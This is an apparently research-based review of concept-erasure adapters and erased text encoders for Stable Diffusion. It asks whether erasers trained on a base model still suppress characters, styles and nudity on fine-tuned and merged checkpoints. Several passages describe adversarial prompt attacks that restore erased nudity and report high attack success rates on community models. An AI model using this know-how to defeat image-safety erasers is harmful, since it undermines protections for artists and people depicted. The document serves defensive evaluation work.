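# Transfer of concept-erasure adapters to fine-tuned and merged Stable Diffusion checkpoints

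## Base models, derived checkpoints and erasure adapters

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate images from written prompts. Its developers published the weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers learned in training, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can run the model, alter it and share the altered copy. The published models are called base models, and work on erasure usually uses version 1.4 or 1.5. A derived checkpoint is a full set of weights that someone has made from a base model.

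Concept erasure aims to stop an image generator from drawing a chosen thing, such as a cartoon character, a living painter's style or naked bodies. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored finished images, but users with the code could switch it off. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) proposed changing the model's weights instead. Some later methods leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional weights, called an erasure adapter or eraser, that loads on top of the model. An eraser trained on a base model will load onto most checkpoints derived from it, but researchers have seldom measured directly whether it still erases the concept there.

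### From prompt to image

The text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors. In Stable Diffusion v1 it is a CLIP model, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. The U-Net generates the image, starting from random noise. At each step it takes in the noisy image, the step number and the text vectors, and predicts the noise in the image. The program removes some of that noise and repeats. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design in which the text vectors enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, where each region of the picture draws on the words most relevant to it. Training adds known noise to a real picture, has the U-Net predict that noise, and penalises the squared error.

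Left to itself the U-Net follows prompts rather loosely, so the program adds guidance. At every step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_W(x_t,\varnothing,t) + g\,[\,\epsilon_W(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_W(x_t,\varnothing,t)\,], \qquad g > 1$$

Here $\epsilon_W$ is the noise prediction of a model with weights $W$, $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and $g$ is the guidance scale. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt moves the image. Erasure methods use the same term with its sign reversed.

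### How derived checkpoints arise

Full fine-tuning continues the original training on new images and can change every weight. It turns the base weights $W_0$ into $W' = W_0 + D$, where the difference $D$ has as many entries as the model has weights.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes a model to draw one particular subject. It uses three to five photographs of, for example, one dog, all captioned "a [rare word] dog". The rare word is a letter string with almost no prior meaning for the model, so the new subject does not have to displace an old one. Fine-tuning all layers gave the best likeness but caused what the paper calls language drift, in which the model gradually loses the ability to draw other dogs. To counter this, the method also trains on about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs generated by the original model and captioned "a dog". On Stable Diffusion, the whole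 procedure takes about five minutes on one data-centre GPU.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains a small add-on and leaves the base weights fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for language models, and image-model users adopted it widely. A user can keep the add-on as a separate file or fold it permanently into the base weights. Folding it in produces a derived checkpoint like any other.

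Merging needs no training at all. The web interface by the developer AUTOMATIC1111 offers two formulas, in which $A$, $B$ and $C$ are complete sets of weights and $M$ is a number that the user picks:

- Weighted sum: $A(1-M) + BM$
- Add difference: $A + (B-C)M$

Add difference carries over whatever distinguishes $B$ from $C$. ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI Model Merging Examples* uses it to give an ordinary model the ability to fill in missing parts of a picture, by subtracting the base model from a specialised fill-in model and adding the difference to the ordinary model. According to *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), the most popular Stable Diffusion models were for some time enthusiasts' merges rather than base models or plain fine-tunes of them. Merges can themselves be merged, so a popular checkpoint may have a long, undocumented ancestry.

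### Why an adapter loads, and what loading leaves open

Most of a network's layers multiply an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA replaces $W$ by

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. (These letters have nothing to do with the $A$ and $B$ of the merge formulas; both usages are standard.) A layer with 320 inputs and 320 outputs holds 102,400 weights, and a rank-4 update for it needs 2,560. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the two add entry by entry. An adapter strength multiplies $BA$ before the addition; its default is 1.

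Training fits $B$ and $A$ to the values in the base model's $W$. The LoRA file stores these small matrices with the names of their layers, and the software that loads it checks only names and shapes, not the values in $W$. Fine-tuning and merging don't change the names or shapes, so a LoRA trained on Stable Diffusion v1.4 loads onto any v1 derivative without an error message.

A file of random numbers would load as smoothly as a trained adapter if it had the right shapes. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight difference from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Adding a random difference of the same size left the share at 4.8%. The effect comes from the fit between the update and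 the weights it modifies, which the loader does not check.

The fit can fail because the layers around the adapter have changed. During training, $A$ comes to respond to certain patterns in its layer's input, and $B$ to add a certain correction to the output. On a derived checkpoint, the earlier layers may represent those patterns differently, and the later layers may use the correction differently. *OptIMerge* (Shah, Pokle and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which independently fine-tuned models store similar visual features in different channels. Those models restore blurred photographs and had every U-Net weight retrained for that task, so applying the finding to erasers on ordinary text-to-image checkpoints is an inference.

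Other evidence suggests a better fit. The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) cites work in which plain averaging of Stable Diffusion models, each trained on a different share of the data, improved image quality. Averaging would produce incoherent images if those models had rearranged their features. This evidence is also indirect, since none of the averaged models contained an eraser. Ilharco and colleagues note that one can add a weight difference to any model of the same architecture, but they chose the multiplier each time by testing on held-out data rather than assuming it should be 1.

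### The basic erasing objective

Most erasers that work through training share one recipe. Pick the target concept's prompt $c_{\text{tar}}$ (say "Snoopy") and a neutral prompt $c_{\text{neu}}$ (an empty string, or a broader word such as "dog"). Then train the update $\Delta$ so that the edited model's noise prediction for the target matches the original model's prediction for the neutral prompt, or goes past it:

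$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\, \epsilon_{W_0+\Delta}(x_t,c_{\text{tar}},t) - \Big(\epsilon_{W_0}(x_t,c_{\text{neu}},t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{W_0}(x_t,c_{\text{tar}},t) - \epsilon_{W_0}(x_t,c_{\text{neu}},t)\big]\Big) \Big\|_2^2$$

With $\eta = 0$, the edited model should make the same prediction for "Snoopy" as the original makes for the neutral prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives this as the general form for fine-tuning methods. With $\eta$ above zero, the prediction moves beyond neutral, away from the target. Gandikota and colleagues' method, ESD, uses the empty prompt and by default $\eta = 1$. It updates the U-Net's own weights, training for 1,000 steps on images the model generates itself, so it needs no image dataset. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies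 the same loss to an adapter, SPM, that amounts to a rank-1 update, and adds a second term to preserve other concepts.

The effect of an erasure update depends on which layers it changes. When Gandikota and colleagues edited only the cross-attention layers, Van Gogh's style disappeared when the prompt named him, and other painters' styles stayed nearly intact. Editing the remaining layers removed traces of his style everywhere, even from pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota's team recommends that broader edit for erasing nudity, because many prompts produce nudity without mentioning it.

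$W_0$ appears in every term of the formula. The update is added to the base model's weights and trained to match or avoid the base model's predictions. Training uses no derived checkpoint.

### What transfer means

Transfer, then, is the following operation. Someone trains $\Delta$ on $W_0$, so that $W_0 + \Delta$ no longer draws the target. Someone, perhaps a different person, then adds the same $\Delta$ to other weights $W'$, with adapter strength $s$ and without further training:

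$$W' + s\Delta \;=\; W_0 + D + s\Delta$$

Lyu and colleagues use this form to describe applying their adapters to other models. The add difference formula gives the same result, $W' + M\Delta$, when $A$ is the derived checkpoint, $B$ is the erased base model and $C$ is the plain base model.

The definition excludes training a new eraser on $W'$. It also excludes fine-tuning a model that already contains the eraser, because that training starts from $W_0 + \Delta$ and can undo the erasure. Testing whether a transfer worked requires comparing $W' + s\Delta$ with $W'$ on the same prompts. Comparing $W' + s\Delta$ with $W_0 + \Delta$ as well shows how much of the original effect remains after transfer.

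### How researchers measure erasure

CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, according to a CLIP model. After erasure, the score should be low for the target concept and high for everything else, but no threshold shows that a concept is gone. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the base model's Snoopy images scored 74.4. Concept Ablation, an earlier fine-tuning method, lowered the score to 59.8, but CLIP still labelled about 94% of its images "Snoopy" when given a choice between "Snoopy" and the neutral substitute. ESD lowered the score to 44.5, and CLIP labelled only 22% of its images "Snoopy". For DreamBooth checkpoints, a score against the rare word that names the new subject is uninformative, because a standard CLIP model does not associate that word with the subject.

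For nudity, researchers run a detector over images generated from the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark (I2P), 4,703 prompts collected from users, and count what it flags. Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion v1.4. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced the RECE method, reports 260 detections for the unedited model on the same benchmark, 204 of female and 56 of male nudity. The gap presumably comes from what each group counted and how strictly, so totals from different papers are a poor basis for comparison. Even within one paper, methods with similar totals can differ in the mix of detections. In the RECE table, ESD leaves 28 detections (15 female and 13 male) and Concept Ablation leaves 26 (7 female and 19 male).

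A low count on I2P is also weak evidence that an eraser will resist a user who is trying to get around it. RECE had the lowest total in its own comparison, 18, but when *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) tested it with prompts from an attack called MMA, the detector returned 481 nudity labels. The two counts come from different prompt sets, so their ratio isn't meaningful.

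Attack success rate (ASR) addresses that weakness. An attacker optimises prompts to bring the concept back, and ASR is the share that succeed according to a classifier, so lower is better. A low ASR may reflect a strong eraser or a weak attack. Prompts optimised against an erased base model may also be less effective against a derived checkpoint, so the attack should be rerun on that checkpoint. Concepts can also be recovered without optimising prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) also probes erased models by learning a new word vector for the concept from 100 images and by injecting extra noise during generation.

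FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures the distance between two sets of images, using the average and spread of features that an image classifier extracts from each. A low FID against real photographs indicates good general quality, while FID against the unedited model's own output shows how much the eraser has altered. These two measurements can differ widely for the same model. After ESD erased Snoopy, Lyu and colleagues measured an FID of 13.68 against photographs, close to the base model's 13.24. For pictures of Mickey Mouse, which ESD was not meant to erase, the FID against the base model's images was 129, compared with 28 for their adapter. FID also cannot separate damage from harmless variation, and an anime checkpoint will score badly against photographs even with no eraser loaded. Kim and Qi list side effects on neighbouring concepts among the field's under-studied problems.

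Published values for these measures mostly describe erasers on the model they were developed on. *AEGIS* (2026), an erasing method, still uses Stable Diffusion v1.4 for every experiment unless it specifies otherwise. A derived checkpoint has its own values before erasure, sometimes far from those of v1.4, so a nudity count of 100 after transfer could be a large reduction or none, depending on the checkpoint's original count.

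## The case that one adapter serves every derived checkpoint

Lyu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, make the fullest argument that an eraser needs training only once. They published it in December 2023 and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. They object that each run of earlier methods rewrites the weights of a single model, so a company that hosts fifty derived checkpoints would have to repeat the work fifty times, and start over whenever a new rule adds a concept to the list. They propose a library of small adapters, one per concept, trained on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Anyone running a derived checkpoint can load the adapters they need without retraining them.

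### One added term per layer

The adapter is called SPM, for concept-SemiPermeable Membrane. Where a layer of the U-Net would normally compute $Wx$, SPM adds one term:

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

The vectors $v_{\text{reg}}$ and $v_{\text{sig}}$ are a LoRA's $A$ and $B$ at rank 1. The dot product $v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x$ sets how much of the correction $v_{\text{sig}}$ the layer adds. When the input lacks the pattern that $v_{\text{reg}}$ matches after training, the dot product is close to zero and the layer behaves almost as it did without the adapter.

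Lyu's team puts such pairs into the U-Net's linear and convolutional layers and leaves the text encoder unchanged. The pairs add about 0.05% to the model's size. The team also tried ranks 2, 4 and 8 when erasing Mickey Mouse from SD v1.4, and the CLIP score for Mickey stayed between 62 and 63 at every rank.

The argument for transfer is that the adapter adds a correction to the layer's output without storing or overwriting the original weights. On a derived checkpoint with weights $\widetilde W$, the layer computes $\widetilde W x$ plus the same correction, so the checkpoint should keep its own look and subjects. Corrections for several concepts also add up, so a user can combine erasers that were trained separately.

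### Keeping other concepts intact

SPM trains on the erasing objective given earlier, with the empty prompt as the neutral prompt and $\eta = 1$. Used alone, this objective also badly damages concepts it isn't meant to erase. When Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey without safeguards, the FID between the resulting model's Snoopy images and the base model's was 103.5. With both safeguards described below, it was 31.3.

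The first safeguard, Latent Anchoring, works during training. It penalises any change in the model's noise prediction for concepts other than the target:

$$L_{\text{anc}} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_{W_0+\Delta}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{W_0}(x_t,c,t)\,\big\|_2^2$$

Nobody can list every other concept, so the method samples text vectors $c$ with probability proportional to $(1-|\cos(c,c_{\text{tar}})|)^{\alpha}$, where the cosine measures similarity to the target and $\alpha$ is 1 by default. A vector with similarity 0.2 therefore gets a weight of 0.8, and a near-synonym with similarity 0.9 gets 0.1. With this weighting, the anchoring loss strongly preserves the original output for distant concepts but allows synonyms to be erased along with the target. The total loss is the erasing loss plus 1,000 times the anchoring loss.

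The second safeguard works during generation. It is a gate that sets the adapter strength afresh for every prompt $p$:

$$\gamma(p) = \max\big(s_f(p),\, s_t(p)\big)$$

Here $s_f$ is the CLIP text similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, and $s_t$ is the share of the name's tokens (words or word pieces) that occur in the prompt. The token count is there because similarity alone can miss an obvious match. A prompt for a night sky over a village in Van Gogh's style scores only 0.46 against "Van Gogh", although it names him. Both halves of his name occur in it, so $s_t = 1$ and the gate opens fully. With several erasers loaded on a derived checkpoint, each layer computes

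$$y = \widetilde W x + \sum_{c}\gamma^{c}(p)\,(v^{c}_{\text{reg}}\cdot x)\,v^{c}_{\text{sig}}$$

The gate is a good argument for transfer because it depends on the prompt's text and on CLIP, not on the checkpoint's U-Net weights, so fine-tuning the U-Net can't make the gate misfire.

The gate does less for close neighbours of the target. "Superman" has a similarity of 0.89 to "Batman", so by the formula a Batman eraser runs at 89% of full strength on a Superman prompt. Superman still survives largely unchanged in Lyu's samples, which suggests that $v_{\text{reg}}$ is mostly responsible for distinguishing the two. Unlike the gate, $v_{\text{reg}}$ takes the network's activations as input, which can differ on a derived checkpoint.

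*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing method, measured SPM on SD v1.4 with and without the gate. With Snoopy erased, Snoopy's score was the same either way, as the formula predicts for prompts that contain the name. The FID for Mickey pictures was 31 with the gate and 43 without. (Lyu's ablation is harder to reconcile with the formula, since switching the gate on there weakens the erasure of Mickey himself.) The difference matters in practice because popular interfaces can load an SPM file as an ordinary LoRA, which leaves the gate off and applies the eraser at one fixed strength to every prompt.

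### Measured results on the base model

The evidence on SD v1.4 itself is numerical, and it is strong for artistic styles. The table compares SPM with ESD on the CLIP score for the erased concept and on the FID between images of a neighbouring concept generated before and after erasure. Lower scores are better on both.

| Erased concept | Unedited | SPM | ESD | Neighbour | Neighbour FID, SPM | Neighbour FID, ESD |
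|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 74.43 | 55.48 | 44.50 | Mickey | 28.39 | 129.07 |
| Van Gogh | 74.01 | 51.80 | 50.64 | Picasso | 35.39 | 94.88 |
| Picasso | 70.16 | 49.22 | 57.45 | Van Gogh | 43.70 | 94.43 |
| Rembrandt | 71.57 | 32.69 | 34.48 | Van Gogh | 46.89 | 95.26 |

SPM erases styles about as well as ESD or better, and disturbs the neighbouring concept less than half as much. Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling the gate value for styles. The result for Snoopy is weaker, since after erasure CLIP still matched about 80% of the images to the label "Snoopy" over the neutral substitute. Lyu and colleagues respond that the character is visibly gone from their samples, and that pushing the score lower mostly changes other parts of the picture, such as the background.

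Li's measurements lend that answer some support. On their CLIP scale, which runs lower than Lyu's, SPM lowers Snoopy's score from 28.5 to 23.7, and their own method lowers it to 23.5. Thirty people viewed samples from Li's method, and 98% of their votes on Snoopy were that he was gone. That is only indirect evidence about SPM, because methods with similar scores can produce different pictures. Still, people can evidently judge a character gone when its CLIP score is middling. A user who wants a lower score can also train with a larger $\eta$. At $\eta = 10$, Snoopy's score falls to 50.6 on Lyu's scale, and the FID for Mickey rises only from 28.4 to 29.8.

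To test nudity erasure, Lyu and colleagues generated images from the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts, including feet and armpits. SD v1.4 produced 1,509 detections, and the eraser cut that number by 85.3%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered sexual images out of the training data, produced only 27.5% fewer detections than v1.4. The nudity eraser needed special settings, with 15,000 training steps instead of the 3,000 used for other concepts, $\eta = 3$, and a strength of 2.

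SPM's erasure can also be very narrow. After SPM erased *The Starry Night*, a copy-detection score comparing images from before and after the erasure was 0.09 for that painting and 0.84 for Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* (1 is a perfect match).

### The transfer samples

Lyu's team loaded erasers trained on SD v1.4 onto SD v1.5 and three of the most downloaded community checkpoints, ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. The main figure shows a different cartoon character erased from each model, with Pikachu erased from SD v1.5, Mickey from Dreamshaper-8, and Snoopy and Spongebob from the other two. The characters are gone and the rest of each image looks much as it did. Because the figure shows each eraser on only one model, it can't show whether one eraser works equally well on all four.

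A second, more demanding set of samples tests whether an eraser trained only on the word "cat" also works on the elaborate cats that community checkpoints generate, many of them half human. The set has eight pairs of images, four from Realistic Vision, one from DreamShaper and three from ChilloutMix. The cats either vanish or turn into people, and when a humanlike cat becomes a person, the cat ears often remain.

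Lyu and colleagues suggest that the models associate cat ears with people more than with cats, noting that the prompt "cat ears" produces people wearing them on both the official and community models. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the eraser would leave the ears on SD v1.4 too, and transfer has lost nothing. The figure can't confirm this because it has no images from the erased v1.4 for the same prompts.

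Two other examples do include the base model. One prompt asks for a Van Gogh portrait of a humanlike cat, and the figure shows results from SD v1.4 and DreamShaper with the cat eraser, the Van Gogh eraser, and both together. The other asks for a Snoopy comic, on SD v1.4 and Realistic Vision. These are the right comparisons for judging transfer, but each uses only one prompt. The supplement also shows transfers of adapters that replace a concept rather than delete it, such as one that turns the Joker into Batman.

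The nudity samples are the hardest test, because Lyu's team describes ChilloutMix as optimised towards producing such content. They ran eight I2P prompts on SD v1.4 and ChilloutMix, with and without the eraser, and report that the eraser suppressed the exposed body parts on both models. However, they also report a nudity failure on DreamShaper at a strength of 1 in the same supplement.

All of this evidence is sample images. Neither the paper nor its supplement has a table of transfer scores, so there is no CLIP score for Snoopy on Realistic Vision and no nudity count for ChilloutMix to compare with the 85.3% on SD v1.4. Eight prompts are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, since an eraser that failed on one prompt in five would still pass all eight randomly chosen prompts about 17% of the time. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that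 such a table is feasible. It has one for an erased text encoder, with scores on three other models before and after the transfer.

The seven diffusion models in the paper's headline claim apparently include SD v2.1 and the larger SDXL, for which the team trained new erasers. Those results show that the training recipe works on other architectures, but they aren't evidence of whether a finished adapter works on a checkpoint it wasn't trained on.

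### Numbers from adapters that add a style

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) measured transfer for ordinary LoRAs that add a style. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, they moved these LoRAs from SD v1.5 to Realistic Vision v3.0, an earlier release of a checkpoint that Lyu used. A transferred "Paintings" LoRA scored 0.298 on a measure of image quality and fit to the prompt, compared with 0.303 for one trained directly on Realistic Vision. The gap was wider for a style called BlueFire, where the scores were 0.291 and 0.334.

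Their method projects the update onto the directions that the new model's weights span before loading it. For a square weight matrix of full rank, those directions span the whole space, so the projection leaves the update unchanged. Li and colleagues observe that the weight matrices they edit usually have full rank. If the same holds for the square layers of Realistic Vision, the projection there has the same effect as loading the file directly, and the result supports Lyu's position more directly than its authors suggest. The two procedures still differ in layers that aren't square, including the cross-attention layers that read the text vectors. And these LoRAs add something, whereas an eraser has to find a concept and suppress it.

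The same group is more pessimistic about plain loading. Their earlier paper, *LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025), argues that an ordinary LoRA can't move to another base model without further training. Its evidence comes mostly from harder transfers than Lyu's. When Farhadzadeh and colleagues copied an origami-style LoRA from SDXL to SSD-1B, a distilled version of SDXL with a different set of layers, most of the style was lost. On a measure of distance from a LoRA trained on SSD-1B itself, the copy scored 0.17 to 0.20, compared with 0.24 for no LoRA and 0.02 for projection. A checkpoint fine-tuned from SD v1.5 keeps every layer in place, so this result is weak evidence about how well a LoRA would transfer to it.

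Their results on rank are less favorable to SPM. When they reduced the rank of a LoRA from 32 to 1, the transferred version moved further from a natively trained one for two of three styles. For the third, BlueFire, the distance shrank, but the quality score of the rank-1 transfer fell to 0.126, compared with 0.265 for native training. Lyu found that rank makes no difference, but only on the base model, and a rank-1 adapter may have less spare capacity when the underlying weights change.

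### Stacking many erasers

A library of erasure adapters is only useful if people can load many of them at once. Lyu et al. tested this on SD v1.4. With Snoopy, Mickey and Spongebob all erased, the FID for Pikachu pictures was 33 under SPM and 137 under ESD, and SPM's FID against photographs stayed close to the base model's. For larger numbers of erased concepts, they rely on sample images, in which birds, dogs and rivers still look right with 20 Disney characters erased.

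Li and colleagues tested SPM erasers on celebrities. A face-recognition program could identify 90% of the unedited model's portraits of 100 people who were not to be erased. With SPM erasers for ten other celebrities loaded, those ten were completely erased, but recognition of the 100 fell to 52%, or to 5% without the gate. With 50 erasers, the model produced noise with or without the gate. These measurements come from competitors, and celebrities are a hard case because CLIP encodes their names similarly, so one portrait prompt can partly open dozens of gates. Still, the results show that the number of erasers a checkpoint can carry depends on how similar the concepts are. Since this happens even on the base model, whose weights the erasers were trained on, there is no reason to expect a derived checkpoint to carry more.

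### What the single training run saves

The economic argument is the easiest part of Lyu and colleagues' case to check because they publish the formulas. Let $c$ be the number of concepts and $n$ the number of models. Training SPM takes $1.2c$ GPU hours, regardless of the number of models. ESD takes $0.7cn$, and Concept Ablation takes $0.4cn$ including data preparation. Generating an image takes 3 seconds, plus 0.15 seconds for each SPM loaded.

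Their worked example has 20 concepts, 5 models and 60 prompts. SPM needs 24 hours of training, then 300 images at 6 seconds each, which is half an hour, for a total of 24.5. ESD needs 70 hours plus a quarter of an hour for images, or 70.25. Concept Ablation comes to 40.25. The saving is 65% against ESD and 39% against Concept Ablation. (The paper's claim of a speed-up of more than 160 times refers to the slowest method in the comparison, Selective Amnesia, at 4,100 hours.)

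For a single model SPM is the most expensive of the three, so the saving depends on how many models share the eraser. Write $k$ for the rival's training hours per concept and model, 0.7 or 0.4. SPM is cheaper when

$$1.2c + \frac{0.15\,c\,p\,n}{3600} < k\,c\,n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \frac{1.2}{k - p/24000}$$

The number of concepts cancels out. With 60 prompts the threshold is 1.72 models against ESD and 3.02 against Concept Ablation, so SPM pays off from the second model in one case and from the fourth in the other. In GPU hours, for 20 concepts and 60 prompts per model:

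| Models | SPM | ESD | Concept Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.10 | 14.05 | 8.05 |
| 2 | 24.20 | 28.10 | 16.10 |
| 3 | 24.30 | 42.15 | 24.15 |
| 4 | 24.40 | 56.20 | 32.20 |
| 5 | 24.50 | 70.25 | 40.25 |

Popular base models have far more than four derivatives, so Lyu's shared adapter needs much less training time overall. But the comparison also depends on other assumptions, including sixty images per model, which is very few. As $p$ grows, the denominator shrinks, reaching zero at 9,600 images per model against Concept Ablation and at 16,800 against ESD. Beyond those points, SPM takes more total time however many models share it, because the extra generation time exceeds the training time saved. A user can avoid the slowdown by folding the erasers permanently into the checkpoint's weights, but this loses the gate's protection for other concepts, because the gate changes with every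 prompt and can't be folded in.

In the formulas, Lyu's team also assumes, without testing it, that the older methods must be retrained for each model. The add difference formula could carry an ESD edit over to a derived checkpoint too. If that worked, ESD would need 14 hours of training for 20 concepts on any number of models, 10 hours less than SPM. The transferred difference would be as large as the edited weights and would have no gate. Whether it would erase as well as SPM after the transfer hasn't been measured, and neither has SPM's own transfer.

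Checking the result takes more GPU time than any of this. Lyu's protocol for measuring one erased character uses 800 images. Checking 20 concepts with all 20 erasers loaded therefore takes 16,000 images at 6 seconds each, or nearly 27 GPU hours per checkpoint, which is more than the whole library took to train. The same check takes about 13 hours for a model erased by ESD or Concept Ablation. The large saving in Lyu's example therefore depends on loading the adapters onto a new checkpoint without checking that they work there.

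## The case for erasing in the shared text encoder

Lyu's eraser attaches to the U-Net, the part of the model that fine-tuning usually changes most. Another proposal removes the concept from the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. Many derived checkpoints have the same text encoder as their base model, so one edited encoder could replace the original in all of them. The user replaces the text encoder with another of the same shape, so this method isn't strictly an adapter.

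In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) argue that developers often freeze the text encoder when training models, including community models, and that few different encoders are in use. An erased encoder should therefore fit more models than an erased U-Net. They give no figures on how many community checkpoints keep the original encoder. Kim and Qi also expect an erased CLIP encoder to work in any generator that still depends on CLIP. They warn that fine-tuning CLIP takes a large, curated dataset, although Fuchi and Takagi use only four photographs of the target.

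In Stable Diffusion v1, the prompt reaches the U-Net only as text vectors. If the encoder turns "Snoopy" into the vectors for an ordinary dog, even a heavily retrained U-Net receives no vectors for Snoopy. This argument assumes that the checkpoint works with the base model's encoder, that its U-Net responds to the vectors much as the base model's does, and that it generates the concept only when prompted for it.

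### How AdvUnlearn trains an encoder

The fullest measurements come from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Their method, AdvUnlearn, trains the text encoder of SD v1.4 and keeps the U-Net frozen. Each of its 1,000 training rounds begins with an attack. In 30 steps, the program searches for a prefix that makes the partly erased model predict the same noise as the original model does for the concept. It then updates the encoder's weights $\theta$ against the attacked prompt $c^*$:

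$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,\tilde c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\tilde c,t)\,\big\|_2^2$$

The first term is ESD's erasing loss. The second penalises changes to the model's output on ordinary prompts $\tilde c$, which the program draws from 243 prompts of the form "a photo of a [object]". For erasing nudity, $\gamma$ is 0.3.

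Without that second term, an encoder is easy to ruin. When Zhang and colleagues applied plain ESD to the encoder, the ASR for nudity fell to 3.52%, but the FID rose from 16.70 to 59.10. AdvUnlearn reaches an ASR of 21.13% with an FID of 19.34. The same procedure on the U-Net leaves the ASR at 64.79% with a slightly worse FID, so the encoder is the better place to intervene even before any transfer. (SPM's nudity eraser, under the same attack on the same base model, leaves it at 91.55%.)

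Training takes about 22 hours on one workstation GPU, at 79 seconds a round. Using a one-step attack cuts this to less than three and a half hours but leaves the attack success rate at 28.87%.

### Measured transfer to three other models

Zhang's team then put the encoder trained on SD v1.4 into SD v1.5 and two community checkpoints, DreamShaper and Protogen, without further training. The FID and CLIP score come from 10,000 images of everyday scenes, so a high CLIP score is good here. In each pair, the first number is for the model's own encoder and the second is for the erased one.

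| Model | ASR for nudity | Relative reduction in ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 (trained here) | 100% → 21.13% | 79% | 16.70 → 19.34 | 0.311 → 0.290 |
| SD v1.5 | 95.74% → 16.20% | 83% | 16.86 → 19.27 | 0.311 → 0.289 |
| Protogen | 83.10% → 42.96% | 48% | 20.63 → 24.47 | 0.314 → 0.298 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% → 61.27% | 32% | 23.01 → 27.40 | 0.312 → 0.295 |

The erasure transfers fully to SD v1.5. The result is slightly better than on v1.4, though probably by chance. The percentages after erasure are consistent with a test set of 142 prompts, which would mean 30 successful attacks on v1.4 and 23 on v1.5. Much of the effect is lost on the community checkpoints, where the erased encoder stops about half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on Protogen and about a third on DreamShaper.

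The results suggest that erasure weakens with distance from the base model, but they don't establish it. Zhang and colleagues call DreamShaper and Protogen dissimilar to SD v1.4, but they don't measure how far the weights of either have moved. The results show a difference between a close relative of the base model and the two community checkpoints, but not how quickly the effect fades with distance or whether DreamShaper is further from the base than Protogen. DreamShaper's fine-tuning may also have strengthened the concept, which would make it harder to erase at any distance.

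Transfer also seems to depend on which eraser is used. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* introduced S-GRACE, another text-encoder eraser, which takes four minutes to train. In the same kind of transfer test, its ASR for nudity was 22.70% on SD v1.5, 43.97% on DreamShaper and 23.24% on Protogen. DreamShaper again had the worst result, but S-GRACE did about as well on Protogen as on v1.5, so moving away from the base model doesn't by itself explain AdvUnlearn's weak result on Protogen.

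The training objectives may explain part of the difference. AdvUnlearn computes its erasing loss from the noise predictions of v1.4's U-Net. This rewards text vectors from which that U-Net fails to generate nudity, but a retrained U-Net might still generate it from them. S-GRACE uses the U-Net to find attacks, but its erasing loss compares only the encoder's outputs, pushing them away from the original vectors for the concept. This explanation is an inference that neither team tested.

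The loss in image quality is more consistent across models than the erasure is. FID rises by 14% to 19% on all four models, and the CLIP score falls by about 0.02. DreamShaper therefore loses roughly as much image quality as v1.4 but gets less than half the relative protection. Even so, the 61.27% that remains on DreamShaper is lower than SPM's figure on its own base model.

### Sample images from retuned U-Nets

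Fuchi and Takagi tested a gentler case. Their method trains the text encoder for a few steps to increase the ordinary training loss, so that it gets worse at matching the concept's name to four real photographs of it. This takes seven or eight seconds. On SD v1.5, where they trained the encoder, a classifier recognised the object in 85% of images before erasure and 2.6% afterwards, across ten object classes. Their only evidence of transfer is sample images, in which DreamShaper no longer draws the Eiffel Tower and SD v1.4 no longer draws Snoopy when each uses an encoder with that concept erased.

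Fuchi and Takagi conclude that a concept erased from the encoder is sure to be gone from every model using that encoder. The DreamShaper row of Zhang's table contradicts this as a general rule. Both findings can still be right, because Fuchi and Takagi typed a plain request for a landmark, while Zhang's team searched for prompts that would bring back nudity. An erased encoder may be enough for someone who wants a character or building to stop appearing when named in a prompt, but still fail against a user trying to get around it.

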